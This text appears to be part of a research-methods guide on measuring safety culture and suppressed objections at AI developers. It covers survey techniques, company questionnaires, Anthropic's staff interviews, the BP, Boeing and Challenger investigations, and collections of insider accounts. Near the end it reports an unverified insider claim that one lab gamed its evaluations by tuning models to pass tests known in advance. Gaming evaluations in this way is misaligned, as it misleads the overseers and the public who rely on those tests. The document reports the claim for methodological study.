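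The best evidence for any of these methods comes from a phone survey at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked workers whether their managers had harassed them. Some workers answered directly. For others, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so no manager could conclude that a particular worker had complained. Among workers who answered directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. In the other group, the rates were about 6% and 7% after correcting for the complaints that the system had added. Building rapport and not asking which team the worker belonged to made no significant difference.

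These results support using anonymity that protects people even if the researcher breaks a promise. They give less support to private, friendly interviews. A garment worker faces different risks from an engineer with valuable shares, but both have a manager who could punish them.

The effects of whistleblower protections are harder to test, since countries and companies do not adopt them at random. There is some evidence that financial rewards encourage disclosure. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how large corporate frauds in the United States were discovered. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered.

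A bonus for compliance could strengthen the code of silence, because it rewards a clean result. If a team loses its bonus when a reviewer learns about a skipped test, the engineer who mentions the test costs her colleagues money. A company would do better to reward people for revealing problems.

It clearly makes sense to explain legal duties to people who stay silent because they do not know what they may say. However, the case for doing so rests on reasoning rather than trials, and a long legal briefing might alarm people, as elaborate confidentiality promises have. A page of examples of what staff may discuss would be a sensible compromise.

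### Answering on a form instead of aloud

People admit more when they don't have to tell another person. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan (2007) reviewed experiments in which people answered questions about illegal drug use either on a form or computer or to an interviewer. People reported more drug use on the form or computer in 57 of 63 comparisons. The median increase was 30%, which would raise a reported rate of 10% to 13%.

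A survey method that produces more admissions is better only if the additional admissions are true. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) checked this by comparing university graduates' answers about matters such as poor grades with the university's records. Graduates admitted more, and answered more accurately, on a web form than when a person phoned them. Results from an automated phone system fell in between.

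These findings show a flaw in the example study. An interviewer asks interviewees question 6, about doubts they did not raise, while people who decline an interview may answer it on a form. If the second group admits more, part of the difference may come from the form. Having everyone answer questions 5 to 7 on the same form would fix this. During an interview, the interviewer hands over the form, looks away, and afterwards asks whether the person is willing to talk about any of the answers. Some people will tick "yes" and decline to explain, but they might not have admitted even that much aloud.

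### Asking about colleagues

Interviewers can also ask what other people do. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked Cornell students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity event. Of those asked, 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% bought one. The students overestimated both their own generosity and that of others, but their predictions about others were much more accurate.

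People also report more misconduct when asked about colleagues than about themselves. Daniele Fanelli (2009) combined surveys of scientists and found that about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data.

The true share of offenders need not lie between those figures. If one person removes a test result and 50 colleagues hear about it, all 50 can truthfully say they know of a case. People may also repeat rumours, or assume that others behave as they do. Colleagues are most useful as witnesses to visible acts, such as removing a result, and know much less about others' private doubts. The example study therefore includes direct questions about people's own doubts, and uses the vignette to find out what they expect of a typical engineer.

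### Whether people disclose more to an AI interviewer

An AI interviewer might offer the privacy of a form and also ask follow-up questions. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, people talked about their health and feelings with an animated character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid to disclose things, and tried less to manage the impression they made, than those who believed a person controlled it.

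That experiment predates today's conversational systems. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews its Claude model had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Many described social stigma around using AI at work, a mildly embarrassing subject. But Anthropic had no comparison group interviewed by a human, and it acknowledged that people may have answered differently because an AI system was asking about AI.

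Staff of an AI developer may be more guarded with an AI interviewer than the public is, because they know better than most people that such systems keep logs that somebody can read. That would weaken the supposed advantage of an AI interviewer, which is that no person is listening. Thirty interviews are too few to test this, and the example study uses human interviewers.

### Randomised response

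Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. It adds chance to each answer so that nobody can tell what an individual's "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate what share of the group would truthfully say "yes".

Suppose researchers want to know how many of 200 employees would agree with the statement "I held back a doubt about at least one of the six releases."

1. Each person flips a coin twice, where nobody else can see.
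2. Unless both flips are heads, she answers whether the statement is true of her. The probability of this, *p*, is 0.75.
3. If both flips are heads, she answers whether the opposite is true: "I did not hold back a doubt about any of the six releases."
4. She says only "yes" or "no", and never reveals how the coins fell.

Now suppose that 60 of the 200 held back a doubt. On average, 45 of them will get the sensitive statement and say yes. Of the 140 who did not, 35 will get the opposite statement and also say yes. The researcher hears 80 yeses, or 40%, and works backwards. If *π* is the true share and *L* the share of yes answers, then

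*L* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*), so *π* = (*L* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *L* = 0.40 and *p* = 0.75, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%.

The coins also make the estimate less precise. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√(*L*(1 − *L*) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1) = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) / 0.50 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. If all 200 people answered a direct question truthfully, it would be about 3 points.

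The further *p* is from 0.5, the more precise the estimate and the less privacy respondents have. In the example, 45 of the 80 people who say yes held back a doubt, so a manager who saw someone's "yes" could raise his estimate of the chance that they had held back from 30% to 56%. At *p* = 0.9 the standard error falls to about 4 points, but that chance rises to 79%. At *p* = 0.5 the answers give no information about anyone, and the formula divides by zero.

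The method also depends on people following the instructions. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) reviewed six studies in which researchers knew the true answer for each person. Under randomised response, about 38% of the people who had something to admit did not admit it. In ordinary face-to-face interviews the figure was about 42%, so the improvement was small.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that randomised response can even reduce admissions. Innocent people worry that saying "yes" because a coin flip told them to will look like a confession, so they say "no". Mistakes can instead push the estimate up. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann (2017) tested a popular variant by asking about things almost nobody had experienced, such as receiving a donated organ, and it still produced too many positive cases, so a higher estimate is not necessarily more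 accurate.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements are true of them. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four ordinary statements, such as "I changed teams this year" and "I have worked here for more than two years". The rest see the same four plus "I held back a doubt about a release". If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference of 0.3 suggests that 30% of staff held back a doubt.

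This is easier to explain than coin flipping, and nobody has to say "yes" to anything. But someone who answers "five" reveals that all five statements are true of her, so the ordinary statements should rarely all apply to one person. The method is also even less precise. With 100 people in each group and counts that typically vary by about one, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) had a rare chance to test the list experiment and randomised response against the truth. They asked people how they had voted in Mississippi's 2011 referendum on a constitutional amendment to restrict abortion, and compared the answers with the official results. Direct questions substantially underestimated the votes against the amendment. The list experiment came closer to the official results, and randomised response came closest.

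Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) analysed 30 years of list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions. The differences were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some areas close to zero. Most of the research concerned political and social attitudes, and someone who could lose a job and shares over an answer has stronger reasons to hide the truth. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every direct answer is badly distorted.

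List experiments can also appear to detect rare events that never happened. After the 2012 American election, John Ahlquist, Kenneth Mayer and Simon Jackman used one to look for people who had voted under another person's name. The share was nearly identical to the share who apparently reported being abducted by aliens, and careless answers probably accounted for both. A list experiment about removing a test from a release file could produce a similar false result.

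### Why small workforces limit both methods

Randomised response is much less precise inside a company, where there are fewer people to ask. With 30 respondents, the standard error in the randomised response example rises from 7 to 18 points. Suppose the true share is 30% and half of the people concerned would deny it if asked directly, so that a direct question would give about 15%. With 200 respondents, randomised response is clearly more accurate, provided that people follow the rules. With 30, the direct question has a typical error of about 16 points from chance and denial combined, slightly less than the 18 points from chance alone under randomised response.

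Surveying everyone on a small team removes sampling error, but not the noise these methods add to protect respondents. If all 60 people on the safety teams took part, the coin flips in a randomised response survey would still leave a standard error of 11 percentage points. A list experiment would have a standard error of about 26 points. Asking the same person repeatedly would average out the coin flips, but it would also reveal her answer.

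If 800 of the developer's 1,200 staff answered a company-wide questionnaire, randomised response would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to be useful. The 400 who didn't answer would remain a separate problem. The example study would use the method only in such a questionnaire. Its 30 interviewees get the private form instead, because randomised response with so few people would be awkward, would give an estimate that could be anywhere from zero to 65%, and wouldn't show why somebody kept quiet.

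### Companies as respondents

Companies also manage how they appear when they answer questions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI developers for a report that grades their safety practices. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing.

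Participation has varied from one edition to the next.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

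In the latest edition, every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the five respondents averaged 1.83 and the other four 0.58. Safer companies may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives the reviewers more evidence, and completing the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so the gap does not show how much less safe the companies that did not answer are. NDTV reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models.

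Companies that take part can still leave gaps. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of the companies' answers shows that Z.ai chose "prefer not to answer" for the whistleblowing section in Winter 2025. In 2026 it chose "no changes since last year", which skipped the section again. Google DeepMind chose the same option, but it had answered the questions in the previous edition. "No changes since last year" can therefore mean either a full set of answers or none.

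xAI's case is suggestive. In Winter 2025 it was the only respondent to list nothing but violations of law among the concerns that its whistleblowing policy covered. It also acknowledged that the policy spelled out none of the listed provisions against retaliation. In the next edition it gave no answers at all. The company may have had other reasons, but a survey that publishes unflattering answers gives companies a reason not to return.

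FLI warns companies that it will publish their answers in full, asks them to leave out confidential information, and lets them skip questions that would be "difficult/inconvenient". The Index is meant to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards, which is a reasonable aim for a campaign but gives the person filling in the form a strong reason to make the company look good.

When asked which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, OpenAI replied in identical words in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 that the policy forbids retaliation and that the law already treats dismissal and demotion as forms of it. That may well be legally correct, but it is company language, and it does not show whether an employee who read the policy would know what it protected her from.

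Companies sometimes make unflattering admissions even when their answers will be published. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. Publishing answers also lets current and former employees contradict their company, which they could not do with the private answers to METR's questionnaire.

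The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies claim, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The institute would do better to ask questions that are harder to answer by citing a policy, such as how many safety reports a company's reporting channel received last year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still work there. A company could refuse to answer or lie, but if it lied, insiders could dispute the number it gave.

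### Anthropic's interviews with its own staff

In December 2025 Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a rare case of an AI developer interviewing its employees and releasing the results. The study covered how staff used Claude, the company's own model, at work. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August, interviewed 53 of them, and examined records of how employees used Claude for programming.

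Staff estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. They also worried about losing skills, talking less to colleagues and eventually making themselves redundant.

Anthropic disclosed how it recruited its interviewees. Notices in internal chat channels drew 68 responses. Researchers also chose 20 varied teams and wrote directly to 207 people, of whom 64 (31%) answered. They interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic notes that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been keener to take part. Comparing the 68 volunteers with the 64 people who answered a direct request would help show how much this mattered.

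The answers were not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits to please their listeners, and may have misremembered how they worked 12 months earlier. It recommends collecting data anonymously in future.

Staff can also give inaccurate accounts without trying to make a good impression. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on some tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. They weren't judging their own employer's product. The tools have changed since then, but the trial shows how wrong a sincere estimate of one's own productivity can be. Anthropic's usage records show that Claude was taking more steps without human input than six months earlier, which supports what staff said about delegating work but doesn't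 confirm that they got 50% more done.

The critical answers need as much care as the favourable ones. An engineer who fears that Claude will replace her is expressing a real worry, but she is also telling the public that her employer's product is good enough to do her job. Anthropic could publish the remark with little harm to itself, so its presence in the report is weak evidence that staff felt free to criticise the company.

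A study of safety objections that used the same design would probably get less candid answers. An employee who admits that Claude doesn't help her much risks little more than an argument about how she uses it. If she tells an interviewer from her own company, under her own name, that she kept quiet about a safety objection to a release, she opens herself to blame and implies that her manager is hard to approach.

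## Checking accounts against records and reporting them

In the example study, 11 of the 30 current staff tell the interviewer some version of "objections now delay releases". That sentence contains three claims: releases have been late, objections made them late, and this did not happen before. A speaker can be right that releases have been late and wrong about the other two claims.

Triangulation means checking a claim against sources whose errors have different causes. An engineer may misremember a delay because she is proud of having objected, but her pride wouldn't affect the dates in the release calendar. If her account and the calendar agree, a single mistake is unlikely to explain both.

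### One claim and six sources

| Source | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with the person who objected | What she said, to whom, and what answer she got | She may credit her objection with a delay that had another cause |
| Interview with the person who decided | What else he was weighing that day | He may remember being more open to the objection than he was |
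| Meeting notes | Who raised a doubt, and what the meeting decided | The writer may soften a dispute or leave it out |
| Planned and actual release dates | Whether a release was late, and by how long | They give no reason, and someone may have overwritten the original plan |
| Incident log | Outages and failures that could also explain a delay | Staff may log only what they have to, or the logging rules may have changed |
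| Observation of a release meeting | How people respond to a doubt today | People may behave better with a visitor in the room, and past meetings are out of reach |

The quickest check is to compare planned release dates with actual ones. The first three releases went out on the planned day, although staff had filed five formal objections to the first two. The last three were late. According to the coded transcripts, hardware failures delayed the fourth and sixth, and a vice-president's safety objection delayed the fifth by nine days.

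The researcher then asks both sides about the fifth release. The vice-president says he refused to approve it until the team had repeated a safety test. The release lead says the computers were down, so the release would have been late anyway. The incident log records a six-day outage that began on the planned release date. The meeting notes show that the team started the repeat test when the computers came back and finished it three days later. Both men are telling the truth, but the vice-president's objection explains only three of the nine days of delay.

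The evidence therefore supports only the claim that one objection by a vice-president delayed one release by three days. The researcher has found no delay that followed an objection from anyone more junior, which an engineer deciding whether to speak up would want to know.

The earlier objections could also have had an effect without delaying a release. Management changed the second release after an engineer objected, but kept the date. A team that expects objections can also add spare days to its schedule, so an objection could hold up the work without making the release late. The researcher should ask for the first date the company gave its staff and every later version of the plan.

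Documents can share a source too. If the release lead writes the meeting notes, updates the calendar and fills in the incident log, agreement among these records shows only that he is consistent. In an embedded assessment, evaluators might be able to read the original test output instead. Researchers doing an interview study have to negotiate access to at least one record that someone else made.

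### Ten people repeating one rumour

Of the 11 people who say that objections delay releases, only one attended the meeting about the fifth release. The other ten heard about the meeting later. The researcher asks them when and where, but not from whom, because the answer would name a colleague. All ten describe the same lunch or a conversation that followed from it.

Shared mistakes can also suggest that accounts have a common source. Eight of the ten people say the release was two weeks late, when it was nine days late. People who had seen the delay for themselves would probably make different mistakes. Historians use the same reasoning to work out which manuscripts were copied from which.

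Suppose an employee is three times as likely to tell a particular story if it is true as if it is false. One such account turns even odds into odds of three to one, or a 75% probability. Ten such accounts with unrelated errors would raise the odds to 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one. If nine of the ten employees are only repeating what the first one said, the odds stay at three to one, because those nine would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. Real cases often fall in between, because people who attended the same meeting also talk about it afterwards.

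The researcher can still report how many people believe the story, but should count the ten as one source for the event.

### The Baker panel at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Although BP paid for it, the panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at BP's five American refineries, according to the Chemical Safety Board.

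The panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers and contractors and 349 managers, supervisors and professionals at the refineries, as well as corporate managers up to the chief executive. An anonymous survey with 65 statements drew 7,451 responses from a workforce of 10,298, or 72%. Consultants reviewed safety systems on site, and the panel and its staff went through more than 340,000 pages of documents. BP withheld legally privileged documents, a few it considered sensitive, and some emails.

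The panel's staff chose the hourly workers from lists that BP and the union had compiled together, except at one refinery without a union. Nobody from BP or the union sat in on those interviews, but a BP lawyer attended the interviews with senior refinery managers and corporate managers. The panel believed that both groups were generally candid, but the managers had an obvious reason to be careful with a company lawyer present.

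The interviews were most useful for explaining why the records contained so few reports. BP's confidential hotline, Open Talk, received only two reports about process safety (the prevention of major leaks, fires and explosions) from the American refineries in 2005. Most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of Open Talk, and others said they would not use it because they doubted that it was anonymous, so the low number was weak evidence that workers had few worries. At Texas City and Toledo, and to a lesser extent at Whiting, workers also said that colleagues sometimes kept quiet about incidents for fear of the consequences. People who spoke up could be seen as troublemakers and given less attractive work.

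The survey results only partly supported this. At Toledo, 30% of operators disagreed that the refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, but at Whiting only 9% did. The survey was better than the interviews at showing how widespread a view was, and small changes in wording affected the answers. A quarter of Toledo's operators said they could not challenge their supervisor's decisions on process safety without fear. When the statement named refinery management instead, 52% said this.

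BP already had some of this in writing. A 2003 audit had criticised the "blame" culture at Texas City, and a consultant had reported in 2004 that many people at Toledo saw incident investigations as punitive. The interviews confirmed those findings and linked them to the unused hotline.

The most alarming discovery did not require an interview. At Whiting, the consultants found pressure trapped between safety valves and the rupture disks beneath them, which are thin seals that burst when pressure gets too high. Trapped pressure can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the problem in every quarterly log for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

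Nobody had run the survey before, so the panel could not use it to tell whether the culture was improving. The panel relied on other evidence to judge that the culture appeared to be improving at Texas City and Whiting.

On the day the report came out, BP promised to carry out its recommendations, according to Reliable Plant, but later events give reason to doubt how much changed. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $87 million, mostly over hazards at Texas City that it said BP had agreed in 2005 to correct. BP contested the fines. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people. Neither event shows what effect the panel had, because the fines concerned an earlier agreement and the well belonged to a part of BP that the panel had not reviewed. But they show why a company's promise to act on a report is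 poor evidence that its practice has changed.

### The expert panel at Boeing

After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Under an ODA, the FAA lets a company's own employees approve designs and carry out inspections on the agency's behalf.

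The panel conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with employees of Boeing and the FAA. It also read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys. Boeing and two unions had run the surveys, so the panel could not choose the questions. Nondisclosure agreements kept proprietary information out of its report. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand. The briefing may have been harmless, but the panel could not tell how it affected their answers.

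In its policy documents, Boeing named Speak Up, an internal reporting system, as a preferred channel for safety concerns. Interviewees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A count of Speak Up reports would therefore have missed many of the concerns staff raised.

The interviews also showed that a reorganisation was incomplete. Boeing had moved the engineers who act for the FAA under new supervisors to protect them from pressure. Some of the engineers said they had little or no contact with these supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure, which supported the engineers' accounts. A researcher who had only the new organisation chart would have recorded the reform as complete.

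The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether such measures worked, and Boeing supplied none. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but a company may also decline to share figures it has.

In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and the FAA said it was tracking each one to completion. Completing a recommendation still might not change how staff behave. For example, Boeing could explain Speak Up's anonymity to every employee, as the panel recommended, and employees could still distrust it.

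Boeing says Speak Up received more than six times as many reports in the first two months of 2024 as in the same months of 2023. The increase could reflect greater trust, more defects or more publicity. An obvious trigger was the accident on 5 January, when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The panel's report can hardly have caused the increase, because it appeared at the end of the two months.

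### The nuclear industry's five methods

The nuclear industry has tried to make this mixture of sources routine. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) combines document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. It is guidance based on expert opinion, so it has no findings about a particular company to compare with those about BP and Boeing.

Assessors first describe the culture as impartially as they can, then compare it with what it should be. The IAEA warns that an assessor's idea of a good culture can otherwise distort the description. If the researcher in the example study believes that staff should use the formal objection procedure, a year without formal objections will look like a year in which nobody objected.

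Focus groups, in which several employees discuss a subject together, show what people are willing to say in front of colleagues, which private interviews cannot. Suppose six engineers agree in a group that anyone can stop a release, and two of them later say in private that they would never dare. The private answers are probably closer to what those two believe. The group's unanimity is also a finding, because it shows that none of the six was willing to contradict the official view aloud. Averaging the group and private answers would obscure both findings.

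The IAEA acknowledges that an assessment like this seldom produces clear results, and that large organisations contain subcultures. It also says that managers often change policies or procedures and expect the culture to follow, which rarely works if people's assumptions stay the same. Boeing's half-finished reorganisation fits that description.

The guidance is for organisations that assess themselves in order to learn, so the people asking the questions may be colleagues of those answering. Outsiders can use similar methods. Shaw describes guidance that Britain's nuclear regulator issued in 2020 on interviews, focus groups and other qualitative methods, which its specialist inspectors can use to assess a change in culture.

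### How archives overturned the story of Challenger

At BP and Boeing, interviews exposed problems that official documents hid or failed to explain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger is the opposite case. A presidential commission had described production pressure and rule violations at NASA, and the press took this to mean that managers had knowingly broken the rules to launch on time.

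Vaughan expected to confirm that story. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that it had looked like a typical case of misconduct. She defined misconduct as requiring rule violations, so she set out to check the ones the commission had listed, according to a passage from her book quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

In the National Archives, Vaughan read the documents and interviews behind the commission's report and found that its members had misunderstood NASA's language. For example, managers had "waived" launch restrictions. A waiver at NASA was a formal step with its own procedure, though the word sounds like ignoring a rule. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were completely consistent with NASA's rules.

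Vaughan concluded that, over several years, engineers and managers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets and judged the risk acceptable each time. Each safe return made the next judgement easier, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Punishing a few rule-breakers would not have fixed the problem, because people had followed the rules.

Besides using the archives, Vaughan interviewed people and learned the technology from engineers, including Leon Ray, the NASA employee closest to the problem. The official inquiry had a sampling problem as well as a problem with vocabulary. Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that the commission and journalists had mostly ignored Ray and that working engineers were under-represented at the hearings.

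The case gives researchers a reason to check what words meant to the people who used them, though obeying the rules did not make the launch a sound decision, and formal records can make a decision look more orderly than it was. If an engineer at the invented developer says that a manager "waived" a safety test, the researcher should find the release rules in force that month. If those rules allow a waiver when an equivalent test exists, the manager broke no rule, and the researcher should ask whether the other test was equivalent.

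### Judging culture from outside

Researchers without access have to rely on what companies publish and what others can count. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, relied on published documents for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored 12 companies against 65 criteria and published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. Anthropic got 90% for its written commitments to a speak-up culture. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

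SaferAI acknowledges that it assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its speak-up score by adding a paragraph that no employee ever read, while a company that handled objections well but wrote nothing down could score zero. The scores are most useful for identifying promises to ask staff about. If a company's framework includes a promise of anonymous reporting, the interviewer can ask employees when they first heard of the channel and whether they would trust it. The same questions exposed the weakness of BP's hotline.

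Counting staff seems more objective. In March 2026 a Mint column reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, that 373 people worked full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Glass.ai drew on LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but none provided its own figure. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number, because safety work was part of all its key teams. xAI did not respond. Glass.ai probably missed people without informative public profiles. It may also have overcounted, since it included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounty programs.

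Much of the dispute is about what to count. The invented developer has 60 people on safety teams, or 5% of its staff. Suppose another 180 people spend a fifth of their time on safety. Counting everyone who does any safety work gives 240 people, or 20%. Counting hours gives the equivalent of 96 full-time staff, or 8%. All three figures are correct, but none shows whether anyone listens to these people before a release.

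The columnist argued that having to search LinkedIn for such numbers suggests safety may not be the priority the companies claim. It is fair to criticize the companies for not publishing the numbers, but their silence is weak evidence about their culture, because companies keep many figures private. They could settle the matter by publishing a count and the definition they used.

### What to print for each finding

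The example study reports each finding with a confidence grade and the evidence for and against it. A report that says only "staff told us objections now delay releases" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the claim.

The researcher defines the grades before the analysis, so that a welcome finding doesn't get an easier test. A finding gets a high grade if a record that someone else made at the time supports the accounts of at least two witnesses. It gets a moderate grade if it rests on one witness whose account fits the records, or on several witnesses without a record. Hearsay and guesses about motives get a low grade. Serious contrary evidence lowers any grade by one step. A colleague grades the findings separately, and the two discuss any differences.

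| Finding | Confidence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vice-president's objection delayed the fifth release by about three days | High | Three people at the meeting; meeting notes; incident log | The release lead considers the outage the main cause |
| Objections by more junior staff now delay releases | Low | Ten people, all repeating one account | No such case in the calendar or meeting notes |
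| Staff stopped posting doubts in the shared channel before the fourth release | High | Seven people who used the channel; its message history | None found |
| They stopped because the release lead asked them to bring doubts to him in person | Moderate | Four people who heard the request; the drop followed within days | The later releases were smaller, and some staff already used a private chat group |

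The last two rows separate a change from its cause because the message history can show that the channel went quiet, but not why. Separating them lets a reader accept the change and reject the explanation, which isn't possible if the researcher writes only that "the release lead silenced the channel". To grade a cause, the researcher asks what else changed at the same time and what would probably have happened without the supposed cause.

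A report that gives a number of witnesses should also give the size of the group they came from. "Three people at the meeting" means more if readers know that five attended, one of the others remembered it differently and one declined to talk. But a manager can use such detail to work out who spoke. For small groups, the report should give a range, such as "two to four", and describe anyone whose role identifies them, such as the vice-president, only in terms that person has approved.

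A grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, and a poorly supported claim can still be important. Suppose one person has heard that somebody removed a failed test from a release file. The accusation could harm an innocent team of eight if printed, but omitting it could hide the most serious event of the 18 months. The researcher can report an unverified allegation about test records, say which record would settle it, and say whether the company provided that record.

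The Baker panel let BP comment on the report's factual accuracy but kept sole responsibility for the final text. It also sent BP its consultants' preliminary factual findings before finishing the report, so that BP could start fixing problems. The example study follows the same rule on comments and the final text, and prints the company's reply beside the finding it disputes. The release lead can reply separately, because colleagues will recognise him and his interests may differ from the company's.

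The researcher sends the company the findings, but not the quotations, after checking that no finding contains a detail only one speaker could have supplied. The company's reply should change a grade only if it contains evidence. For example, an email showing that the release lead made his request after the channel had gone quiet would refute the fourth finding, but a statement that the company has always welcomed objections would not change the grade.

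## What the accounts gathered so far can support

Employees of AI developers have described the safety culture at their companies to researchers, campaigners and journalists, and some have published their views under their own names. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these people were chosen at random, so their accounts can't show how common an opinion is among staff. They may still show that a problem exists, or what one person saw.

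Six questions help to sort the accounts: whom the collector asked, who answered, what protected the speakers, who chose the material that readers see, what anyone checked, and what a reader can then infer.

### Two collections from 2024

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on national security risks from AI, which the U.S. State Department had commissioned. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone's team spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The team shared excerpts of what some of the staff said in private, without naming the speakers or their companies.

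One person worried about what the report called a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which did not want to slow its work down. Another feared that their lab could not contain a highly capable system, although it expected to build one soon. Leaving out the companies' names protects the speakers, but readers can't tell whether both complaints concern the same lab, and no lab can check a complaint that might be about a rival. The four companies did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment, but this means little because the excerpts did not identify which companies were being criticized.

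Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Staff without such doubts had little reason to use it. So the report's statement that "many" technical staff privately considered their lab's security inadequate doesn't show what share of staff held that view.

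The most checkable allegation in the report comes from a person with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, who judged that the lab was gaming its evaluations by adjusting models to pass tests known in advance. Training records could confirm or refute this, but only if someone knew which lab's records to check.

Harris also reported that many of the people who confided in Gladstone expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This motive for silence is distinct from fear of losing one's job. Someone who keeps quiet for this reason may be objecting forcefully inside the company, so public silence is poor evidence of agreement.

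The 17 interviews that McLean published two months later for FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, are easier to judge because he printed his questions and listed the weaknesses of his sample. However, they are less relevant to safety culture inside AI developers. He asked how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Everyone he approached already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Four participants said that recklessness or a lack of care by developers could contribute to the end of humanity, but they were making forecasts and did not describe how any company had handled an objection.

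### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's interviews and stories

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former staff of leading developers. When it began its campaign in 2025 for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, it reported that many of those interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected a formal report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

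AIWI added that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies. This is unsurprising, since people who agree to talk to the organisation campaigning for publication are likely to support it. It is harder to explain their ignorance of the reporting systems this way. People interested enough in whistleblowing to speak to AIWI should know more than most colleagues about the official channel, so if they don't know how it works, the rest of the staff probably know less. This reasoning would not apply to people who turned to AIWI because they couldn't find the official channel. AIWI also said that its conversations had left a fairly good impression of at least one company, which suggests that it was not passing on only complaints.

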